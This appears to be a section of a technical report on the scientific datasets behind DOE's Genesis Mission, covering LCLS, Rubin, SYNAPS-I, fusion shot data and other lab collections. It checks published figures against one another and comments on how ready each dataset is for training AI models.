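Each step discards data based on current ideas of what matters, and later models cannot learn from the discarded data. A small or poorly ordered crystal may produce spots so faint that the veto rejects the image as a miss. Rejected images would also be useful for training a model to recognise misses or detector faults. In the electron experiment, two electrons that arrive almost together may look like a single peak. A better model might be able to distinguish them using the original signal, but not using a list that contains only one arrival time.

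Compression mainly affects the background of a crystallography image. Much of this background is noise, but some is diffuse scattering, a faint pattern between the spots that carries information about how atoms move together. The tests that found no harm measured known results, such as the map of a protein's electrons, so they could not show whether compressed images keep the information needed to answer new questions.

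Nicholas Sauter and David Mittan-Moreau of Berkeley Lab told the SLAC workshop that some crystallographers accept lossy compression, while others would rather collect data more slowly and lose nothing. They argued that this may be a false choice, because a larger number of slightly degraded images can still give a clearer result. More images help with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not if the software removes the same faint feature from every image. They also noted that crystallographers "invariably reprocess the data with better parameters" later, which is a reason to write as much as possible to disk.

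As a partial remedy, LCLS's pipeline can save a chosen fraction of events without reduction, so that scientists can check the reduced events against them. If it saved one in 1,000 images from a 16-megapixel camera this way, they would add up to about 1.1 gigabytes a second, or 48 terabytes in a 12-hour shift. That is about 1% of the 100 gigabytes a second that LCLS expects to keep.

Six such shifts would yield as much data as the entire training set for MAXIE, an AI model that SLAC researchers are developing to reconstruct and interpret X-ray images. That set has about 286 terabytes of images from several kinds of detector. *The LCLStream Ecosystem for Multi-Institutional Dataset Exploration* (Rogers, Coffee and colleagues, 2025) described training on all of it as a goal, but the results so far came from a much smaller, labelled set. A random sample would still contain few examples of rare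 events, which are often the ones scientists most want to find.

### Who can use LCLS data

LCLS keeps each experiment's data on disk for four months and on tape for ten years, with a second copy on tape at NERSC. Users can ask to have old data restored to disk, and Thayer and colleagues found that these requests became more common as AI spread. By default, only members of the experiment's team can open the files. Outsiders need the team's cooperation or a published dataset, such as the diffraction images some teams have released through the Coherent X-ray Imaging Data Bank, a public archive.

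To read LCLS data, team members used to have to run software at SLAC. With LCLStream, an authorised user elsewhere can request data by naming the experiment, the detectors and the kind of reduction. A job at SLAC reads and reduces the data, and a buffer passes the reduced data to the user's programs over the network. In tests with Oak Ridge, data reached a computing job there within seconds of leaving the detector.

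Pamela Schleissner, an LCLS researcher, went further in SLAC's June 2026 article, saying that with AmSC, analysis that "used to take days or weeks can now happen in real time". The Oak Ridge test supports her point about moving the data quickly, but it used only five computers and did not show that a full analysis could keep up with the fastest cameras.

### Rubin's images, alerts and catalogs

Rubin's data are easier to predict because the telescope repeats the same task every clear night. Its camera takes a 3,200-megapixel, 8-gigabyte image every 40 seconds, and the telescope returns to each part of the sky about every three nights, according to *Ready, Set, Process*, a SLAC article from May 2025. The survey will last ten years.

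Software compares each new image with an older one of the same area. If something has moved, appeared or changed in brightness, the software issues an alert with the position, the brightness and small images of the spot. SLAC expects about 7 million alerts a night, or nearly 8,000 per image if the telescope takes 900 images in a ten-hour night.

Rubin's own planning figure has long been about 10 million. Both figures are estimates, and the actual number will vary with the weather, the density of stars and how large a change has to be before the software reports it. One variable star can set off hundreds of alerts over the survey, so neither figure is a count of new discoveries. Rubin sent out its first alerts on 24 February 2026.

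To build the catalogs, software combines many images and measures the position, brightness, colour and shape of billions of stars and galaxies. Rubin plans to reprocess all its images for each roughly yearly release, so that later catalogs use better software and more data.

The survey's data totals differ more than the alert counts do. SLAC's June 2026 article gives 30 petabytes, while SLAC's *Ready, Set, Process* (2025) gives 20 terabytes of raw images a night, reaching 60 petabytes by the end of the survey, and 500 petabytes after processing. The 500 petabytes include processed images and catalogs, so that total is consistent with either of the others, but the gap between 30 and 60 petabytes is harder to explain.

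Sixty petabytes over 3,000 nights is 20 terabytes a night. But 900 images of 8 gigabytes each make only 7.2 terabytes a night, or about 22 petabytes over the survey. Rubin's original plan was to save two 15-second exposures of each area, which would double the nightly total to 14.4 terabytes. An image every 40 seconds suggests a single, longer exposure. Both plans also need calibration images, which add to these totals. The 60-petabyte figure therefore most likely reflects the older plan and the 30-petabyte figure the newer one, though SLAC does not explain in its article what it counts.

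Rubin's products also have different rules of access.

| Product | Who can use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Anyone | Within minutes |
| New images | Scientists with Rubin data rights | After 80 hours |
| Released images and catalogs | Scientists with Rubin data rights | At each release |
| Released images and catalogs | Anyone | Two years after the release |

Scientists in the United States and Chile have data rights, as do named researchers from other countries that contribute to the project. FedScoop noted that they need an account to use Rubin's online platform.

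The 80-hour delay exists because the images can reveal secret US satellites. SLAC runs Rubin's US Data Facility, whose tasks include carrying out the observatory's security policy (Bolton, 2025). New images go into a separate encrypted store with about 2 petabytes of usable space (Veraldi, 2026, *USDF Infrastructure*), enough for about 100 nights at 20 terabytes a night.

SLAC shares the later processing with centres in France and the United Kingdom. Yang (2026), in *Rubin Multi-site Data Movement for DRP Processing*, explained that Rubin connected two existing programs, Butler and Rucio, for this purpose. Butler records what each file contains, such as the time, the instrument and the part of the sky, and Rucio manages the copies at the different sites. A program can therefore request every image of one galaxy without specifying which country the files are stored in.

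### S3DF and the S3AI test bed

The SLAC Shared Science Data Facility (S3DF) serves both instruments and more than two dozen DOE projects, and it is SLAC's infrastructure partner in AmSC. It combines ordinary processors, GPUs, fast flash storage, disks and tape, according to SLAC. Its published capacities include:

- about 74 petabytes on its largest disk system, of which about 61 were in use in 2025;
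- 1 petabyte of fast storage for LCLS users who need results during an experiment;
- a link of 1.6 terabits a second between its two data centre buildings, where Veraldi recorded a peak of about 900 gigabits a second in February 2026.

The buildings can draw up to 6 megawatts, about a quarter of what Frontier uses. Thayer and colleagues estimated that S3DF could handle the analysis for 80% of LCLS experiments and that the other 20% would need a supercomputing centre such as NERSC.

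S3DF's storage may need to become faster as well as larger. In July 2025 its fast storage and main disks together peaked at about 30 gigabytes a second. That was the highest rate on record rather than a hard limit, but LCLS alone expects to keep more than 100 gigabytes of data a second by the end of the decade.

The SLAC Sandbox for Streaming AI (S3AI) is a rack of servers attached to S3DF, close to laboratories where engineers can connect real detectors. Researchers and companies use it to test which combinations of chip and AI model can process data as they arrive. In one test, a model that reconstructs the shape of extremely short X-ray pulses ran 100,000 times a second on a Graphcore system, according to SLAC's *S3AI*. This is just fast enough for the 93,000 pulses a second that LCLS demonstrated in 2025. At a million pulses a second, LCLS would need about ten such systems or have to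 skip nine out of ten pulses.

A model also has to be updated when the experiment changes. With SambaNova chips, the team trained one in less than ten minutes, fast enough to do between two LCLS measurements. SLAC has also written software that puts trained models onto the programmable chips near a detector and can replace their learned values without redesigning the circuit. The S3AI team is still building an automated service, so for now users work directly with the team's engineers.

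### Four projects that combine datasets

SLAC takes part in many Genesis projects, including SYNAPS-I, which analyses X-ray images, and Q2C, which searches physics data for signs of dark matter. It leads two of the projects in the table and co-leads AI Universe.

| Project | SLAC's role | Data it joins | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAAC | Leads | X-ray and neutron measurements, theory and scientific papers | Better catalysts for industry |
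| AIMS-LEAF | Leads | Measurements of plants at several scales, with different techniques | Predicting how a genetic change affects a plant |
| AI Universe | Co-leads | Rubin, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and other cosmology experiments | Training large AI models of the universe |
| LAMBDA | Partner | Structural biology data from X-rays, neutrons and electrons | Making separate collections searchable and usable together |

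SLAC's June 2026 article describes aims for all four but gives no measured result, such as a catalyst found or a prediction tested. Their value depends largely on how well they match data from different instruments. In ISAAC, for example, an X-ray measurement shows the state of a catalyst's atoms, and a published paper may report how fast the catalyst works. An AI agent can learn from the two together only if the material, temperature and surrounding gas were similar in both cases. Papers often leave out some of these details.

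AIMS-LEAF has to connect measurements at different scales, because a genetic change might alter a protein, then the structure of a cell wall and finally the growth of the whole plant. If researchers measured the protein in one group of plants and the growth in another, differences in soil or light could look like effects of the gene. In the long term, the project aims to predict how plants behave in a range of environments, so it needs measurements from many of them.

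LAMBDA's techniques reveal different parts of the same molecule. X-rays scatter from electrons and show most atoms well, neutrons are better at locating hydrogen, and electron microscopes can image large assemblies that do not form crystals. The files are large and mostly stored in separate archives. SLAC's electron microscopy centres alone collected 1.7 petabytes between June 2024 and April 2025. LAMBDA plans to use a lakehouse, although most of its data are images rather than tables.

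AI Universe has the clearest way to match its data, because every galaxy has a position in the sky. Rubin will measure the shapes and colours of billions of galaxies but can only estimate their distances. DESI, on a telescope in Arizona, splits the light of far fewer galaxies into separate wavelengths and measures their distances much more precisely. Where the two surveys overlap, a model could learn to predict DESI's distances from Rubin's images, then predict distances for galaxies that DESI never observed. Many of those will be fainter than any in the training data, so astronomers will need other ways to check the predictions. The project also has to decide who may use a model trained on Rubin's catalogs during the two years before the catalogs become public.

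## Datasets from the other laboratories

Outside SLAC, the open-science data behind the Genesis Mission range from images of battery grains to simulated universes. Many of the laboratories that hold these data are infrastructure partners in the American Science Cloud (AmSC), but that does not prove that researchers can find their datasets in the catalog. In January 2026, the AmSC team had filled a prototype catalog with partners' datasets but did not list them, and the AmSC website still calls the services "early prototypes".

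| Collection | One record | Usual format | Who can use it | State in AmSC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and neutron images | A detector image with the sample's position or angle | HDF5 | The experiment's team until publication | SYNAPS-I uses file transfer and job submission |
| GlueX, Jefferson Lab | Readings from one particle collision | EVIO for raw data | The GlueX collaboration | Test case, through the HAIDIS project |
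| Fermi Data Platform, Fermilab | Varies by experiment | Often ROOT | Mostly each experiment's collaboration | Partner; on the list of May demonstrations |
| Lattice calculations, FemtoMind | A snapshot of a computed field | Varies | Varies by collaboration | Partner; on the list of May demonstrations |
| OpenCosmo, Argonne | A simulated particle, galaxy or clump of dark matter | HDF5 | Anyone, for selected simulations | Connection planned |
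| Energy Data Exchange (EDX) | Files with a description | Mixed | Anyone for public entries, members for private ones | Partner; on the list of May demonstrations |
| CM2US minerals data | A row of a table | CSV | No general terms announced | 90 tables loaded in an April test |
| DeepLynx, Idaho | A component and its links to others | Network of records | Depends on the project | Partner; on the list of May demonstrations |
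| Joint Genome Institute | The sequence of a DNA fragment | FASTQ | Anyone, after release | Supplies data and test cases |
| OPAL automated biology | An experiment and its result | None announced | No general terms announced | Planned use |

HDF5 files store large arrays of numbers together with their descriptions. EVIO and ROOT are formats from nuclear and particle physics, and FASTQ is a text format for DNA sequences. The team's January slides give no sizes for most of these collections.

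### SYNAPS-I: X-ray and neutron images

SYNAPS-I (Synergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence) has published more results than the other projects here. Alexander Hexemer of the Advanced Light Source leads its team of about 60 researchers at Berkeley, Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC. The project covers imaging at seven user facilities, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). Most of these facilities are synchrotrons, rings in which fast electrons give off X-rays for many experimental stations, called beamlines.

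DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities produce tens of petabytes a year, according to Meta (2026), which developed two of the models that SYNAPS-I uses. Older detectors took an image every six seconds, while newer ones take 100,000 a second. The SYNAPS-I team wants to automate two slow steps in processing the data: reconstruction, which turns detector readings into a picture, and segmentation, which outlines and labels the objects in it.

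The team began with a kind of reconstruction called ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping steps, and at each step *j* the detector records a pattern of scattered X-rays,

*I<sub>j</sub>* = |*F*[*P*(*r* − *r<sub>j</sub>*) × *O*(*r*)]|²,

where *O* is the object, *P* the shape of the beam, *r<sub>j</sub>* its position and *F* the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. The detector measures only the brightness of the waves and loses their phase, meaning how their peaks line up. The overlap makes up for this because each part of the object has to be consistent with several patterns. Conventional software guesses *O* and *P*, calculates the patterns they would produce, compares them with the measurements and corrects the guess, usually over many rounds.

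This takes a great deal of computing. A scan of one square millimetre generates 200 terabytes at 16 gigabits a second, according to Argonne National Laboratory. At that rate, recording it would take about 28 hours. If scientists had to wait for the analysis, they could not correct a mistake in the scan while the sample was still in the beam.

SYNAPS-I replaces most of the repeated guessing with a neural network with the physics of the imaging process built in. The team tested it on microelectronics and quantum samples at a beamline of Argonne's Advanced Photon Source. ASNT's *Real-Time AI Transforming Large-Scale Imaging at National Labs* reports that one GPU analysed 1.3 terabytes as the data arrived, while a comparable experiment without AI would have needed about 2,500 GPU-hours. It also reports results 100 times as fast as similar experiments without AI, with ten times the resolution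 and contrast.

The two speed figures probably describe different comparisons. If the network had cut GPU time by a factor of 100, it would have needed 25 hours for the 1.3 terabytes, or about 14 megabytes a second, which is slow for a modern detector. The gain in resolution is probably not due to AI alone, because ptychography can already show detail finer than the beam. The instant pictures were preliminary, and the team sent the saved data to Argonne's computing centre for refinement. The network mainly helped scientists see what they were measuring during the experiment.

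A network that works at one beamline may fail at the next, because the pattern depends on the beam as much as on the object, and every beamline has a different beam. *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (2025), from a group at Argonne, describes this problem and a way to reduce it. The researchers combined beam shapes measured at real instruments with computer-generated objects. This let them train on many more combinations of beam and object than anyone had measured, without first reconstructing each image by the slow method.

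Old data can help as well. *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction* (2026) used 7,446 past datasets from a single beamline at the Advanced Light Source. The researchers trained a model on some of them and tested it on data from different years, which is stricter than testing on a random sample because instruments change over time. Training took 21 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what the conventional analysis of Argonne's one experiment would have taken. A model of this kind could therefore quickly save more computing time than its training used, if it keeps working on new samples.

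For segmentation, the team started with two open-weight models from Meta. DINOv3 learns visual patterns from unlabeled images and helps identify each structure, while Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3) draws its exact outline. Both learned from ordinary photographs, and Hexemer said such models "don't work well for scientific data", so the team fine-tuned them on images from DOE beamlines. Because the weights are open, the team could do this on government computers, where the laboratories keep unpublished data.

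In its main demonstration, the team studied how grapevines respond to drought. A beamline took X-ray images of a vine stem from many angles, and software combined them into a three-dimensional picture. The models then marked the xylem vessels, the tiny tubes that carry water, and showed which had dried out. The whole process took about 15 minutes on 300 A100 GPUs at supercomputing centres including NERSC. Labelling the vessels by hand had taken an expert a month for each stage of the drought.

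At that rate, a series of ten stages takes two and a half hours instead of ten months. In its account, Meta does not give an error rate, such as the share of vessels the models missed or misclassified as dry, or the number of labelled images used for fine-tuning. Without those figures, it is unclear how much checking the experts still have to do. The comparison is also between one person and a large machine, which would use 75 GPU-hours per stage if all 300 GPUs ran for the full 15 minutes.

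Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes an experiment at an X-ray microscope on the laboratory's synchrotron. Without human intervention, a program analysed images as they came in, picked out interesting regions of a complex sample and took high-resolution pictures of them. Such an experiment can survey a large area for hours and save the slow, detailed measurements for a small part of it. As with data reduction at LCLS, later models can learn only from what the first program selected for detailed measurement.

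These results come from separate models, and each demonstration took place at a single facility. The team plans to train one model with at least a billion parameters on several types of data from more than 100 beamlines. The archive for this model holds 50 billion images, according to ASNT, and the team wants to make it much larger. Pooling the data is difficult because the same object looks different in data from different instruments. A water-filled vessel, for example, could be faint in an X-ray image and prominent in a neutron image. The team has yet to report whether a model trained on data from all the facilities beats one trained on a single beamline's data.

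Lee reported that the SYNAPS-I team uses AmSC to move files and start reconstruction jobs, and that it was looking forward to the shared inference service. The software now has to reload a model for each new dataset. A service that kept the models running would save the reloading time at the facilities' 17 tomography beamlines, which make three-dimensional images like those of the vine. In April, according to Corley, the team also moved an AI assistant for the Advanced Light Source onto Argonne's Polaris computer in one afternoon.

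### Nuclear and particle physics

GlueX, an experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, fires high-energy photons at liquid hydrogen. Physicists search the debris for unusual mesons, short-lived particles in which the gluons that hold the quarks together are excited. Each record is an event, the electrical signals that one collision leaves in the detectors. Software uses these signals to calculate the particles' paths and energies, and the resulting data takes up much less space than the signals.

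HAIDIS, a project of the laboratory's data scientists and the GlueX team, works on "inverse problem solving" with these data, in the words of Jefferson Lab (2026). In an inverse problem, scientists know the result and have to work out the cause. A simple example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose collisions produce particles of types A and B, and the detector identifies each correctly 60% of the time and mistakes it for the other type 40% of the time. From 700 particles of type A and 300 of type B, it would on average report

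0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 300 = 540 of type A and 460 of type B.

A physicist who knows the error rates can work backwards from 540 and 460 to 700 and 300. But if chance changes the reported numbers to 560 and 440, the same calculation gives 800 and 200. A shift of 20 particles, well within ordinary statistical variation, changes the answer by 100. Real analyses involve many quantities at once, and AI can help by learning which causes are plausible. Physicists can't train it on raw GlueX events alone, because they need simulated collisions that match each true cause with the signals it would produce.

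AmSC chose HAIDIS as one of three test cases for its basic procedure for training a model. The other two come from the power grid and fusion.

Fermilab in Illinois is contributing the Fermi Data Platform. The laboratory takes part in experiments with very different detectors, including neutrino experiments and the CMS experiment at CERN in Switzerland. Physicists proposing a data project called TREASURE named incompatible formats as the main barrier to AI in their field, where experiments generate exabytes of data. They wanted to convert collision data from different detectors into a common set of tokens, like those a language model uses, so that one model could learn from several experiments. The model could not learn from any detail that the tokens leave out.

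FemtoMind, a project of Jefferson Lab and Fermilab, starts from calculations instead of measurements. Theorists study the force between quarks by dividing a small region of space and time into a grid, or lattice. The links between neighbouring points each carry a 3 × 3 table of complex numbers that describes the gluon field. A grid of 64 × 64 × 64 × 128 has 33.6 million points and four links per point. With 18 eight-byte numbers per link, one snapshot takes

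33.6 million × 4 × 18 × 8 bytes = about 19 gigabytes.

A study may need hundreds or thousands of snapshots, and then further calculations on each. Jefferson Lab says FemtoMind uses AI agents to make these workflows more efficient. Labels are less of a problem because the theorists set the inputs. But each snapshot takes a lot of supercomputer time, which a badly chosen setting can waste. ESnet listed FemtoMind, HAIDIS and the Fermi Data Platform among the demonstrations for a meeting in May 2026.

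### Cosmology

OpenCosmo gives researchers access to simulations of the universe that Argonne's cosmologists run on DOE supercomputers. The simulations track a vast number of particles, most of which represent dark matter, as gravity pulls them into clumps where galaxies form. Suppose a simulation has a trillion particles and stores the position and velocity of each as six four-byte numbers, with an eight-byte label. One snapshot then takes 32 terabytes, and 100 snapshots take 3.2 petabytes. A catalog of the clumps is far smaller, which lets many users work without copying the particle data.

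AmSC's user-facility partnership lists "seamless access to peta-scale cosmological data" through OpenCosmo as one of its five projects. The most useful service would let researchers search a simulation and extract part of it at the computing centre that holds it, since few universities can store several petabytes.

Salman Habib of Argonne is the contact for OpenCosmo and leads Quarks to Cosmos (Q2C), one of ModCon's early model teams. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes its subject as "physics-informed AI", which combines experimental data with theory and simulation. One common method adds a penalty during training whenever a prediction breaks a known law, such as conservation of energy.

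Simulations are close to ideal as training data because scientists know every particle's mass and position. But real telescope images contain clouds, faulty pixels and overlapping galaxies, and a model trained without them may mistake them for something physical. Q2C therefore needs both simulated and telescope data, and has to check that they describe the same quantities.

### Minerals, energy and reactors

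The National Energy Technology Laboratory runs EDX, an online library for energy research. Its varied contents may include maps of underground rock, spreadsheets of water chemistry, and reports on old wells. Researchers can share files publicly and keep unfinished work in private areas.

Such records matter to CM2US (Critical Minerals and Materials to Unlock Supply), a ModCon team led by Argonne National Laboratory, which describes the team's goal as a digital map of the supply chain "from mining to market". In April 2026, in one of AmSC's clearest data tests so far, the team uploaded 95 CSV files (plain-text tables). Software worked out the structure of each file and created 90 tables in the lakehouse, which also appeared in the catalog automatically. Corley reported that the procedure took less than two hours to build and run, but did not explain why there were five fewer tables than files.

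The test removed much tedious work, though staff still had to set up the storage space by hand. Software that detects structure mainly identifies which columns contain numbers, dates or text. Suppose one file gives the lithium in a sample as 0.5 and another as 5,000. If the first is in per cent and the second in parts per million, the samples are equally rich. Without the units, a model would treat the second as 10,000 times richer. Finding the units may require a person to read the original report or telephone the laboratory.

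DeepLynx, from Idaho National Laboratory, stores engineering data as linked records. The record for a reactor pump might link to its drawing, the pipe it feeds and its temperature readings. If an engineer changes the pump, a program can follow the links to find what else the change affects. This structure suits AI agents better than a folder of separate documents, as long as the links are correct.

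Peter Suyderhoud is AmSC's contact for DeepLynx and leads Prometheus, the ModCon team for nuclear power plants. In April, the Prometheus team connected its agents to the AmSC catalog so they could look up relevant material before asking a language model for an answer. How much engineering data the agents can use will depend on companies as well as software, because reactor designs often contain trade secrets or fall under export controls.

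### Genomes and automated biology

The Joint Genome Institute in Berkeley sequences the DNA of plants, fungi and microbes for outside researchers. Its basic record is a read, a string of the letters A, C, G and T from one fragment of DNA, with a reliability score for each letter. Programs assemble overlapping reads into a genome and then predict where the genes are and what they do.

The sequences have a standard format and are easy to load into a model, but their functions are often unknown. Researchers have tested only a small share of genes in the laboratory and infer the functions of most others from their similarity to known ones. A model trained on these descriptions may therefore learn predictions from earlier programs as if they were measurements. A good data card would show which functions were tested and which were inferred.

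Berkeley Lab names the institute as a source of both data and scientific questions for AmSC, and gives OPAL (Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories to Accelerate AI-Driven BioDesign) as one of the main examples. AmSC plans for agents to analyse the results of an automated experiment and help choose the next one. OPAL shares this test case with FAMOUS, a ModCon team that wants to predict what proteins do.

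Automated laboratories could avoid some of the problems with old archives. A robot can record the temperature, ingredients and time of every step, and it can keep the failed experiments that scientists seldom publish. A model trained only on experiments in which bacteria grew cannot learn which conditions kill them.

Automation also produces data that are hard to fit into a computer's memory. The plant laboratory at Oak Ridge National Laboratory takes hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point instead of the three colours in an ordinary photograph. Oak Ridge used Frontier to test a method called D-CHAG on these images. The method cut the memory needed to train a large model by up to 75% without reducing accuracy. Such methods make more of the existing data usable, but they do not supply missing image descriptions or correct wrong ones.

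### Exabytes held, petabytes curated

DOE's accelerator-based facilities reported in the January slides that they have "exabytes of high-quality scientific data" and "multiple petabytes of curated data". These facilities include the X-ray, neutron, nuclear and particle physics sites described above, but not the genome institute or EDX.

The wording is loose, but it allows a rough upper limit. "Exabytes" should mean at least two, or 2,000 petabytes, and "multiple petabytes" presumably means fewer than ten. The curated share would then be less than

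10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5%.

Even that share may not be ready for training. Under ModCon's working definition, data are AI-ready if a program can load them into a model with one command and they come with the necessary metadata. Data that physicists curated for a published measurement may not meet that definition.

Not all of the other 99.5% is valuable, since it includes calibration runs, noise and raw signals that scientists have already reduced to a smaller and more useful form. Some of it is also usable without much curation. DINOv3 can learn from unlabelled images, so a large archive of ordinary beamline pictures may be valuable even if experts have annotated only a few thousand. The facilities would have to count datasets by purpose to show how much is ready, but their slides give only the two totals.

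An outside estimate looks more precise. Thompson (2025), in *Genesis Mission datasets*, listed 30 collections that the mission might use and put the total at about 3,636 petabytes. Several entries do not hold up well:

- The largest, 1,000 petabytes, is for the weapons laboratories' classified archives, which are outside open science.
- Another 700 petabytes is for records from the Summit and Frontier supercomputers. That is close to the capacity of Frontier's storage system, which many projects share, and is not the size of a known dataset.
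- The figure for the Rubin Observatory is 60 petabytes, twice what SLAC now gives.
- The 100 petabytes for cosmology is what one simulation wrote. Simulations commonly write temporary copies in order to restart after a failure, so the data worth keeping may be much smaller.

The first two entries make up 47% of the total. Thompson also assigned 80 petabytes to the Joint Genome Institute, 16 to EDX and 10 to Jefferson Lab's accelerator, but the quotations he gave in support don't contain these totals. He converted all 3,636 petabytes into 909 quadrillion tokens by assuming that four bytes of any file are worth one token of text. This makes little sense for detector images, in which millions of neighbouring pixels may record only background.

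The vine project gives an idea of how many skilled people curation takes. Lee expected AmSC to improve data processing for "hundreds of experiments each year" at the 17 tomography beamlines. If 300 experiments a year each produced one volume as complex as a vine stem, and each volume took an expert a month to label by hand, the work would keep 25 experts busy all year. Automatic segmentation greatly reduces that work, but experts still have to label the examples for fine-tuning and inspect the results.

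In April 2026, ModCon's data team had 26 listed members covering all fields of science. They register existing open data, help to document and curate new datasets, test software for automating this work and set rules. The team also gives each of 14 model groups a contact person. By April, researchers could reach eight catalogs, holding petabytes of data, through the mission's central catalog. The team planned to certify datasets for the mission's use, but its April slides did not show how many had passed.

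Researchers may be underestimating the work of extracting and cleaning data. When ModCon asked its model teams what they most wanted AI to speed up, seven named surrogates (fast approximations of slow simulations) and four named data extraction and cleaning, which ranked 12th of 13. ModCon expected this task to become more important as the teams gained experience.

ModCon is building a toolkit that lets general AI agents, such as Claude or Codex, run data-cleaning programs and handle HDF5 files. The data team has also tested several tools that measure how ready a dataset is for AI. It used an Anthropic model to compile a comparison of the tools from the team's own reports, and warned that missing or undocumented information might have led to errors.

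## What the civilian challenges draw on

In March 2026, DOE opened 17 of its 26 challenges to applicants. It left out one on buildings and eight on nuclear security, which NNSA handles separately. For most of the 17, AmSC's partners can supply relevant data or a suitable computer. But some of the most important data belong to companies, and some do not exist yet.

The table combines the partner list with the Department of Energy (DOE) document *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which described each problem in February 2026. A match is "documented" if DOE, a laboratory or a project team has linked the resource to the problem, and "inferred" if the match is based only on subject matter. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or system, kept up to date with new measurements.

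| Problem | Data DOE names | AI methods DOE names | Possible source in AmSC | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Live data from machines, products and supply chains | Agents, generative AI, digital twins | Computing centres; no obvious source of factory data | Inferred |
| Biotechnology | Genomes, other molecular data, images | Models linking genes to traits, digital twins | Joint Genome Institute | Documented |
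| Critical minerals | Mineral analyses, geophysical data | Physics-based AI | CM2US tables | Documented |
| Nuclear energy | Decades of operating data | Surrogates, agents, digital twins | DeepLynx, through Prometheus | Documented |
| Fusion | Data from fusion experiments and test stands | Foundation models, surrogates, digital twins | DIII-D Digital Twin, Stellar-AI | Documented |
| Nuclear cleanup | Over 30 years of records from waste plants | A foundation model for several kinds of data | Equinox, which is late | Documented |
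| Quantum algorithms | None | AI that designs algorithms and circuits | Computing centres | Inferred |
| Quantum systems | No specific dataset | Live error correction and control | Computing centres | Inferred |
| Microelectronics | Data on materials and devices at several sites | Joint design of materials, chips and processes | SYNAPS-I images of chips | Inferred |
| Data centres | Energy-use records | Machine learning, digital twins | VEE-ARIES | Inferred |
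| Autonomous laboratories | New data from each experiment | Robotics, live analysis, hypothesis generation | OPAL | Documented |
| Materials design | X-ray, neutron and nanoscale measurements | Foundation models, generative AI, agents | User facilities | Documented |
| Particle accelerators | Operating records | Digital twins, physics-constrained learning | User facilities, with MOAT | Documented |
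| Fundamental physics | Particle collisions, nuclear decays, sky surveys | Reasoning models for several kinds of data | Jefferson Lab | Documented |
| Water for energy | Observations of air, land and water | Surrogates, faster Earth system models | E3SM data, Oak Ridge | Documented |
| Power grid | Utility data | Deep learning, reinforcement learning | VEE-ARIES, for emulation only | Documented |
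| Underground energy | Seismic, chemical, biological and water data | Physics-informed learning, digital twins | EDX | Documented |

Twelve of the matches are documented, but that does not mean the data are in AmSC's catalog. For nuclear cleanup, the document links the problem to a computer, while the records come from DOE's waste plants. In two other cases, the link is to a research team. William & Mary (2026) announced a physics award for a team that includes Jefferson Lab, Brookhaven and SLAC. Georgia Tech researchers will work with Oak Ridge on models of water for energy in the Tennessee Valley.

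### Fusion

DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. It makes plasma in short pulses called discharges, or shots. *Towards Large-Scale Heterogeneous Data Organization for Scientific Foundation Models* (Chen, Bouchiat and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 kinds of measurement from the machine. The fastest sensors take about 50,000 readings for every one from the slowest. Five kinds of measurement supply 87% of the numbers a model would take in, so it may learn those well and neglect slower quantities that matter just as much. The data also has gaps where sensors failed or other equipment interfered with them.

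The clearest public test of what AI can learn from these data is a model called IGNITE. Steiner, Jalalvand and colleagues (2026), in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture*, trained it on shots from 2018 to 2026, using Oak Ridge's computing centre. It works like a language model for plasma:

1. Encoders turn each 50-millisecond slice of measurements into tokens.
2. The model receives 20 slices, or one second of plasma, and the planned settings of the machine's controls, such as heating and gas.
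3. It predicts the tokens for the next slice, adds them to its input and repeats this until the shot ends.
4. Decoders turn the tokens back into measurements.

Small errors can build up because each prediction depends on earlier ones. If a quantity drifted upwards by 1% at each step, after 80 steps, or four seconds, it would be 1.01<sup>80</sup> ≈ 2.2 times its correct value.

When trained on 1,000 shots, the model began to memorise its training data, and its error on unseen shots started rising after 12 to 15 passes through the data. Training on 90% of the full set of 8,600 shots gave better results on unseen shots, even early in training. For one shot held back from training, the model predicted the overall course of the discharge but was less accurate on fine detail at high frequencies. The team has not yet tested the model's predictions against plasma physics.

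The 8,600 shots contain only about 12 hours of usable plasma data. Genie, the Google video model whose design the team adapted, was trained on about 30,000 hours of video (6.8 million 16-second clips). The team also removed shots in which the plasma current differed too much from the plan. This makes the data cleaner but leaves few examples of the disruptions (sudden losses of the plasma) that operators most need to predict. And because the team split the shots at random, similar shots from the same experiment could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

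IGNITE is not described as part of Fusion-FM, ModCon's early project to build a foundation model for magnetic fusion, but any model trained mainly on DIII-D shots would be limited by the same shortage. One alternative is to train on simulations, as General Atomics is doing for its digital twin of DIII-D, which is also one of AmSC's infrastructure partners. According to NVIDIA, which works with the company, plasma simulations take hours to weeks even on the fastest supercomputers, while surrogate models trained on them are fast enough to use while the reactor is running. That comparison covers speed, not accuracy, and a surrogate will repeat any errors in the simulations it was trained on.

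Stellar-AI, led by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, could help produce more simulations. *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the project as aiming to speed up fusion research through detailed simulations and as connected to NSTX-U, the laboratory's fusion experiment.

Some of the missing data will need new experiments. A fusion power plant would expose the reactor's materials to fast neutrons, extreme heat and plasma particles at once. CATF pointed out that no existing facility can reproduce those conditions, so an AI model can only extrapolate from separate tests of each kind of damage or from simulations that nobody has fully checked.

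### The power grid

The Department of Energy (DOE) has computers and test equipment for work on the grid but lacks the most important data. In February it said that the utility sector "has critical grid data" and that its partnerships with grid operators could bring those data in. DOE publishes hourly electricity demand by region, but a model that helps run a grid also needs details that utilities normally keep private, such as switch settings, transformer readings, fault records and customers' meter data. Many of these are commercially sensitive or could help an attacker.

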